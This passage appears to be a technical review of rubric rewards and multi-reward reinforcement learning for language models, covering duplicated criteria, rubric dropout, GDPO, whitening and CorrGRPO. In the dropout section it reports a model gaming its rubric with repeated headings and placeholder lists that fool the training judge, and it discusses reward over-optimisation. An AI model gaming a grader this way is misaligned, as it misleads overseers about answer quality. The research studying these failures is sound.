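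Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. In this system, one model plays all five roles and reads the same sample answer each time, so a criterion may recur because the model tends to write it for every prompt. The roles also rate the importance of their own criteria, so a point that several roles consider important gets a high weight and counts several times.

Exact matching also treats agreement inconsistently. If two roles both write "Cites reliable sources", the system counts the point once, but if one of them writes "Uses trustworthy sources" instead, it counts the point twice, even though the roles agree just as much in both cases. A designer who believes that agreement is informative could merge the paraphrases and choose how much to raise the merged criterion's weight, so that the total no longer depends on wording.

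The roles were useful. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the system picked the better answer 55.1 per cent of the time on the JudgeBench benchmark, compared with 45.1 per cent for asking one generic evaluator for criteria five times. Both methods removed exact duplicates in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether exact matching is the best way to remove duplicates.

The independence assumption matters even more if the reward isn't a weighted sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) estimates an answer's overall quality from its verdicts, using a statistical method that examiners apply to test questions. It assumes that, among answers of the same quality, the verdict on one criterion carries no information about the verdict on another. Near-identical criteria violate this assumption. The three verdicts on the library recommendation agree because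 their criteria check the same sentence, but the formula would treat them as three separate pieces of evidence that the answer is good.

### Dropping related criteria together

Yang, Guo and colleagues studied what a language model learns from a rubric that never changes. They trained models on medical and science rubrics using an inexpensive judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on new prompts, and GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers.

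In medicine, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising, to 72 per cent. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, ignores a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps that ignore that criterion.

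Near-copies weaken this protection. Suppose a rubric states a requirement r times, and each copy has an independent chance f of being dropped. The requirement disappears only if all r copies drop out at once, which has probability

f × f × … × f = fʳ

With three copies of a criterion and f = 0.5, the probability of dropping all three is f³ = 0.125. On the other seven steps out of eight, at least one copy remains and still rewards the same behaviour. *Block dropout* drops or keeps all the copies together, so the requirement disappears with probability f, or half the time. The formula f³ is slightly simplified, because training drops a fixed number of criteria. If it drops 15 of 30, the chance of losing all three copies is (15 × 14 × 13)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 11 per cent.

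To form the blocks, the researchers convert the text of each criterion into a vector and link any two criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. If a block of linked criteria is too large, they treat its members separately. One of their published examples, a prompt asking at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation), shows the limits of this method. Two criteria require the answer to say that cases peak between the ages of 2 and 3, but they are in different blocks, so dropping one block leaves the other copy active. One of those blocks also contains a separate requirement about the condition's medical name.

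The table gives the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped independently | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped independently | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Block dropout scored higher than independent dropout in all six comparisons (three model sizes and two subjects), by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the evidence for these gains is thin. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, with one exception, and the exception shows how much luck may matter. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, they trained two models with each kind of dropout:

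| 4-billion-parameter model, medicine | Earlier run | Later run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dropout | 26.2 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Block dropout | 25.1 | 25.9 | 25.5 |

The reported gain of 2.8 points comes from the later runs. Independent dropout did better in the earlier runs, and the average gain across both pairs is only about 0.9 points. The two runs with independent dropout differ by 3.1 points, more than any of the six reported gains, and the later of the two scored no better than training on the full rubric, which scored 23.2. Still, the results of all six comparisons are in the same direction, which is encouraging, and the 7-point gain from independent dropout in science is too large to dismiss easily.

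Dropout doesn't correct the extra weight of a repeated requirement. Every criterion stays in the reward about equally often, so over many steps, a requirement with three copies still has about three times the weight of a requirement with one. Block dropout only ensures that the model regularly trains on steps where the requirement earns nothing. To make each requirement count once, a designer still has to merge the copies or reduce their weights.

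Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried POW3R, a form of reweighting that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most among the answers. It scored 27.0 in medicine, 1.2 points lower than the full rubric. They suggest that it may have put more weight on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit. A difference this small in a single run is weak evidence against POW3R. It is also weak evidence about the pairwise method, because POW3R doesn't weight criteria by importance.

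Dropping too many criteria creates the opposite problem, because a dropped criterion that has no copy is a missing attribute on that step. At a dropout rate of about 60 per cent, the medical score was 27.7, again below the full rubric's score. The researchers had expected dropout to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

To find missing criteria, Qi and colleagues list the requirements that a prompt states or clearly implies, then check whether a criterion covers each one. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling, so a polished 500-word email with no subject line would get full marks.

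Annotators found missing criteria in 47.4 per cent of the human-written rubrics and 36.7 per cent of those written by language models. Missing criteria were more common than redundant ones in both groups, and annotators agreed about as well on them as on redundancy. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.69 for detecting missing criteria, and the three indirect signals scored between 0.57 and 0.59. Flagging every rubric would score about 0.57 if 40 per cent of them were missing criteria, so the indirect signals were no real help on this task either.

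This check depends on the prompt, which may not state what makes an answer good. Fu and colleagues give the example of a request to analyse every company listed on NASDAQ. A single evaluator wrote a rubric that gave 3 points for listing all the companies and nothing for admitting that one answer couldn't cover them all. An answer with superficial notes on each company could score well under that rubric.

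The five roles filled this gap but also produced overlapping criteria. The table groups the nine criteria that Fu and colleagues print for the multi-role rubric.

| Concern | Criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the request is too broad | 2 | 6 |
| Avoids overgeneralising | 2 | 5 |
| Five other concerns | 5 | 14 |

The first two concerns account for 11 of the 25 points, or 44 per cent. If the designer merged each pair into one criterion worth 3 points, these concerns would account for 6 of 20, or 30 per cent. Exact matching leaves both pairs in place because the criteria in each pair are worded differently.

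The broader criteria still improved training. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several kinds of rubric and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 25.6 per cent before training, 28.7 after training with criteria from a single evaluator, and 32.1 with criteria from the five roles. *Chasing the Tail* refines the criteria by comparing strong and varied answers. With that method the model scored 27.0 per cent, less than with a single evaluator's criteria, so refining a rubric doesn't necessarily help more than a simpler method.

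When Fu and colleagues removed one role at a time, the system's accuracy at picking the better answer usually changed only moderately. They conclude that the system doesn't depend on any one role. This is probably because the other roles had written similar criteria, in which case the overlap would help protect against omissions. The designer can keep this protection without distorting the weights by having the roles generate criteria independently and merging the repeats before training starts.

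Designers can also add criteria after seeing a model fail. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, a system called RIFL adds a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures. These penalties address omissions that someone has already noticed, but a new penalty can overlap with an existing criterion. For example, a penalty for empty headings would partly repeat a requirement that the answer be well organised.

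Splitting a broad criterion into narrower ones can improve coverage. Qi and colleagues describe a rubric with a single 10-point criterion requiring a summary to be "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". The judge can't give partial credit to a summary that is accurate but dull. Qi and colleagues found such bundling in 60.0 per cent of the rubrics written by language models and 26.3 per cent of those written by people.

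However, splitting a criterion can increase its total weight, as it can with attributes that people weight by hand. If all criteria have equal weights, a criterion split into five parts counts five times as much as any other, so the designer should divide the original weight among the parts.

The rubric for nursemaid's elbow shows how splitting criteria can also produce repeats. It comes from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics whose criteria are generated automatically, from coarse to fine. Its medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, compared with about 12 in HealthBench-Hard. The prompt for nursemaid's elbow asks only for an age range, but the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the answer to mention the wider range of ages at risk, and another requires both ends of that range as numbers in the same sentence. Three concern the decline after age 5, including one that requires a section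 titled "Upper Age Limit". Others cover anatomy, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

Some of these finer criteria add precision, but several mostly add rules about wording and layout. A doctor who replied "usually 1 to 4, most often 2 or 3" would answer the question well but fail most of the rubric. A model trained on this rubric could gain more points by adding the required heading and phrase than by improving its medical advice.

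Better coverage doesn't always make redundant criteria more likely. In Qi and colleagues' sample, rubrics written by language models were missing criteria less often than human-written ones and were no more likely to contain redundant criteria. But these figures count a rubric with one near-duplicate criterion the same as a rubric with ten, so they can't show whether the broader rubrics contained more repetition.

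## Correlated rewards in the training of language models

A rubric is often only one of several rewards. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash model. Each piece of general writing received one score from a rubric, one from a learned reward model and one for brevity. Rubric and reward model scores are often correlated, because a good answer tends to satisfy both. Correlation affects how training combines the rewards, though it doesn't necessarily make them redundant.

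### From several rewards to one advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) usually combines several rewards into a weighted total for each answer, r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. It then treats these totals like single rubric scores, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation to get the advantages.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that dividing by the standard deviation discards information. Suppose two answers are each scored on two pass/fail rewards. If one answer earns one reward and the other earns none, the totals are 1 and 0, and the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 2 and 0, but the advantages are the same.

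Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding:

Aₖ = (rₖ − average of rₖ in the group) / (standard deviation of rₖ in the group)

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

It then normalises A across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that last step, an answer has an advantage of 0.71 if it passes one check and 1.41 if it passes both.

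This is an improvement if the checks measure different things. If they are two copies of one check, GDPO has doubled that check's contribution.

GDPO also changes the weights. Bai and colleagues show that GRPO in effect multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the reward for a correct answer runs from −3 to 3 and the reward for format is 0 or 1. If their standard deviations in a group are 2 and 0.5, correctness has four times as much influence as format under GRPO. GDPO gives them equal influence, which may not be what the designer intended by those scales. GDPO can also magnify trivial differences. If four answers differ only in a length reward, scoring 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, GDPO turns these scores into −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.

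GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO.

In their experiments on maths problems, they wanted a model to value correct answers more than short ones. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. They then deliberately made the two rewards overlap by giving the length reward only to correct answers.

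| Answer | Points with separate rewards | Points when length depends on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Correctness now affects both terms, so being correct earns a short answer two points instead of one. With GDPO, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The overlap gave correctness the priority Liu and colleagues wanted, and it also made the two rewards more likely to rise and fall together.

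### How shared variation enters the sum

Suppose accuracy and format have a correlation of 0.81 after normalisation. One way this can happen is that each reward consists of a shared part, c, and a part of its own, e₁ or e₂, all uncorrelated and with a variance of 1:

accuracy = 0.9c + 0.44e₁

format = 0.9c + 0.44e₂

accuracy + format = 1.8c + 0.44e₁ + 0.44e₂

The shared part enters the sum once for each reward that contains it, so it accounts for a larger share of the variance of the sum (about 90 per cent) than of each reward (81 per cent).

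Using correlated rewards isn't always a mistake. *MER-R1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to name the emotions that people show in videos. The training rewards recall, the share of the true emotions that the model names, and precision, the share of the named emotions that are true. Replacing a wrong emotion with a right one raises both rewards, but a designer still needs both, because recall detects omissions and precision detects false additions.

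Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give a more general account of what a weighted sum does. They use whitening to turn the normalised rewards into the same number of components, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. There are many ways to do this, and they choose the one that keeps each component as close as possible to its own reward. If Σ is the table of correlations between the rewards, A the list of normalised rewards and w the list of weights, then the components are

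z = Σ^(−1/2) A

and the ordinary weighted sum is

w·A = (Σ^(1/2) w)·z

So the sum applies the weights Σ^(1/2) w to the components instead of w. For example, let the correlation be 0.8, and let the weights be 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. Then

accuracy = 0.89z₁ + 0.45z₂

format = 0.45z₁ + 0.89z₂

accuracy + 0.3 × format = 1.03z₁ + 0.72z₂

The component closest to format has a weight of 0.72, more than twice the designer's 0.3. The preprint's method, WAS-PO, restores the designer's weights by summing the components instead of the rewards, with z₁ + 0.3z₂ as the advantage.

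### Which weights did the designer mean?

Whether 0.72 is an error depends on what the 0.3 was supposed to multiply. Olaleye and colleagues describe two main readings. If the weights apply to the raw rewards, as in GRPO's sum, a correct format is worth 0.3 points whether or not it tends to accompany a correct answer, and correlation needs no correction. If the weights apply to the uncorrelated components, whitening is the right correction. They adopt the second reading, arguing that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length and accuracy are correlated.

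The raw-reward interpretation fits the table of terms and outcomes, where the total weights don't depend on how often two outcomes occur together. The components are harder to interpret because nobody chose them and they change whenever the model's behaviour changes the correlations.

Whitening doesn't fully correct for copies either. Take two rewards that are practically identical, each with a weight of 1. An ordinary sum of the normalised rewards gives the thing they measure a total weight of 2. Whitening reduces each weight to 0.71, for a total of 1.41, when a designer who had included the same check twice by accident would want 1. With n copies the total is √n. (These totals follow from the whitening formula but aren't in the preprint.)

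### When whitening penalises a reward

Whitening can also give a reward a negative weight. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the components in terms of the rewards are

z₁ = 1.49 × accuracy − 0.75 × format

z₂ = −0.75 × accuracy + 1.49 × format

z₁ + 0.3z₂ = 1.27 × accuracy − 0.30 × format

Whitening separates accuracy from format by subtracting some of the format score from the accuracy component, which has a weight of 1. The format component adds some of that score back, but its weight is only 0.3, so it adds less than was subtracted. As a result, training penalises good format with a weight of about 0.3, although the designer wanted to reward it with that weight.

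For two rewards with weights a > b and correlation ρ, the weight on the lighter reward after whitening is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

As the correlation approaches 1, the second part grows without limit while the first stays small. The whole expression is negative when (a − b)²(1 + ρ) is greater than (a + b)²(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

The threshold is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55, for weights of 1 and 0.3, and 0.8 for weights of 1 and 0.5. If the weights are equal, the second part disappears and neither reward can become negative.

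Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the GSM8K word problems. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1 and the format reward had a weight of 0.3. To earn the format reward, an answer had to be correct and have either a set phrase or a box around it. Early in training, nearly every correct answer was also in the right format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. The table gives the average rewards over three runs of each method.

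| Method and reward | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAS-PO, accuracy | 0.675 | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| WAS-PO, format | 0.666 | 0.277 | 0.132 |
| GDPO, accuracy | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| GDPO, format | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.863 |

At a correlation of 0.98, the whitened weights are 2.94 on accuracy and −2.01 on format, which penalizes the right format. Compared with a wrong answer in the wrong format, a correct answer therefore gained about a third as much reward in the right format as in the wrong one. The model could also drop the format without losing accuracy reward, because the grader accepted the last number in any answer. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

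The correlation fell along with the format reward, to about 0.41 at step 50 and 0.19 at step 500. But WAS-PO uses a slow-moving average of the correlation, so it kept penalizing format after the current correlation had dropped below the threshold of 0.55. By the end of training the average must have been below the threshold too, yet the format reward hadn't recovered.

In this run the lighter reward was only for format, but it could have been for safety. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless the designer prevents its weight from becoming negative.

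### Does whitening improve training?

The evidence is mixed. The main WAS-PO experiments trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with up to four rewards: accuracy (weight 1), format (0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2). An answer could earn the last three only if its accuracy score was above zero. The training reward in the table is the weighted reward averaged over all 500 training steps, and test accuracy comes from 500 prompts not used in training.

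| Rewards | Runs | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Test accuracy, GDPO | Test accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

(With four rewards, the test scores cover only two of the three runs.)

With three rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, by 3.8 per cent on average. Its test accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. With four rewards, WAS-PO's test accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than GDPO's, and plain GRPO did at least as well as GDPO.

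Whitening may not be responsible for the gain in training reward, because WAS-PO also changes how rewards are normalised. It normalises each reward across the whole batch, while GDPO normalises within each prompt's group of answers. To separate the two changes, Olaleye and colleagues ran a version with batch normalisation and no whitening, but only with two rewards and three runs. It scored 0.965, against 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO on the same runs. This weakly suggests that batch normalisation, not whitening, caused WAS-PO to score lower than GDPO with two rewards. They have no such comparison for three or four rewards, where the gains appeared.

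The gain also can't be evidence that WAS-PO applied the intended weights, because the training reward is the sum of the raw rewards, which isn't what WAS-PO was optimising. With three rewards and the average correlations from the run, its weights on the normalised rewards were 1.05, 0.30 and −0.15, so it was penalising the length reward. The gain may have come from whitening, which shifted weight towards accuracy, and an answer needed some accuracy before it could earn any other reward. Another possible explanation is that GDPO magnified small differences in length, since the length rewards of answers with some accuracy all lay between 0.61 and about 0.76.

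Bai and colleagues had used whitening a few months earlier, with a different method of normalising each reward. They also tried adding whitening alone to GDPO on a small internal model. Scores rose on five of seven benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on one. The largest gain was in following instructions, from 78.6 to 81.3 per cent. On LongCat-Flash itself they compared only GRPO with their full method, so the effect of whitening alone can't be separated out there. The full method scored 76.1 on a set of hard user prompts, against 65.8 for GRPO, and the two scored about the same on reasoning and coding. They sum the whitened rewards with equal weights, which makes a reversal less likely than in the maths run.

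Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or leaving them unwhitened. Their experiments with three and four rewards didn't follow this advice. The format and structure rewards nearly duplicated a check for whether accuracy was above zero, and the estimated correlation between format and length reached 1.000 at one point. Those runs didn't collapse as the maths run did, probably because the length reward varied too little among accurate answers for the model to lower it much.

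Merging rewards also avoids a problem in estimating the whitening weights. The bound on the error in these weights grows rapidly as the rewards become closer to copies of each other, so the weights are hardest to estimate when the rewards overlap most.

### Changing only the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the sum of the rewards alone and change what GRPO divides it by. The standard deviation of a sum already depends on correlation, because the variance of the sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. But rewards with a large spread dominate it. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead:

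A = (r − average of r in the group) / √(Σₗ Σₘ ρₗₘ)

Here ρₗₘ is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group, and each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself. The denominator excludes rewards that don't vary within the group.

Hu and colleagues point out that duplicating a reward doesn't double the advantage. If the only reward is R, the denominator is 1 and the advantage is R minus its average. With two copies, the numerator doubles, the four correlations are all 1, and the denominator is √4 = 2, so the advantage stays the same. The advantage in ordinary GRPO doesn't change either, because doubling every total also doubles the standard deviation.

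A duplicated reward counts twice when it is added to a different reward. Suppose a language model earns 1 point for citing a source and 1.5 points for answering the whole question. If the designer adds a second copy of the citation reward by mistake, citing a source earns 2 points, which is more than the model earns for answering the whole question.

| Answer | Total, one copy | Advantage, one copy | Total, two copies | Advantage, two copies |
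|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source only | 1 | −0.18 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Answers the whole question only | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 | −0.11 |
| Does both | 2.5 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Does neither | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.78 |

With one copy, CorrGRPO favours the complete answer over the one that only cites a source, but with two copies it favours the latter. The larger denominator shrinks all the advantages by the same factor, so it can't change their order or signs. Hu and colleagues prove that, for the answers to any one prompt, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a single positive number. The correction therefore changes the size of the update for each prompt but not the relative weights of the rewards.

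The denominator can also cause problems when rewards conflict. Suppose half the answers earn 1 point for usefulness and the other half earn 0.5 for security, with no answer earning both. The correlation is −1, so the correlations add up to zero. A small constant in the published code prevents division by zero but leaves a denominator of only 0.001. The advantages are then 250 and −250, compared with 0.87 and −0.87 under GRPO. Hu and colleagues weighted usefulness and security equally in their experiment on agents, which makes all the totals equal and avoids the problem.

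### A coding reward with seven parts

Their coding experiments used a reward with heavily dependent parts:

| What the reward checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The answer follows the required format | 0.05 |
| The syntax is valid | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.05 |
| It runs without errors | 0.25 |
| It passes all the tests | 0.60 |
| Its structure resembles a reference solution | 0.30 |
| It passes all the tests and runs faster than the reference | 0.20 |

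Four of these checks form a chain, because a program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests. Each step has some value of its own, so the checks aren't simply repeats. But the early steps affect the total reward by more than their weights. Valid syntax has a weight of only 0.05, yet a program with a syntax error can earn only the 0.05 for format, so it loses up to 1.45 of the 1.50 points.

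Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
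| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO has the best average at every model size. On the 228 LeetCode test problems, the largest model solved 55 with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. The smallest model's counts were 9, 8 and 7, which are too close to mean much. The results table has one score for each model and method, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 48.9 to 48.2.

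Since CorrGRPO doesn't change the relative weights within a prompt, the gains must come from the size of the updates. Suppose all the answers to a hard problem fail in the same way and differ only in how closely they resemble the reference, by about 0.02 points. GRPO divides by this small spread and gets advantages of about 1. Because only one reward varies here, CorrGRPO divides by 1 and the advantages stay near 0.02. CorrGRPO therefore concentrates training on prompts where some answers are much better than others, which could help whether or not the rewards overlap.

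Dividing every group by the same constant would test this explanation, but the main coding comparison doesn't include such a run. Liu and colleagues tried something similar in their tool-calling task by removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Accuracy fell slightly and the model never learned the required format, so the change doesn't help everywhere.

### Correlated reward models and over-optimisation

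Correlation may also affect how long a designer can safely train on learned reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while people's opinion of the answers improves for a time and then often gets worse. This decline is called *over-optimisation*.

Moskovitz and others (2023) studied over-optimisation with several rewards at once. According to Olaleye and colleagues' summary of the paper, the correlation between the component reward models affects the point at which over-optimisation begins. This is plausible because raising one reward also raises any reward correlated with it. A designer who found a safe limit for each reward separately might therefore set the wrong limits for the combination.

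The remedy in the 2023 paper was to find the *proxy point*, the score beyond which a reward stops being a good guide, and to train the model only until it reaches that score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used this method as a comparison, but with a single reward model, so it couldn't test the effect of correlation. Olaleye and colleagues ran no experiments with learned reward models. LongCat-Flash's writing task combined a learned reward model with a rubric, but Bai and colleagues don't report where over-optimisation began or how that changed with the correlation between the two.
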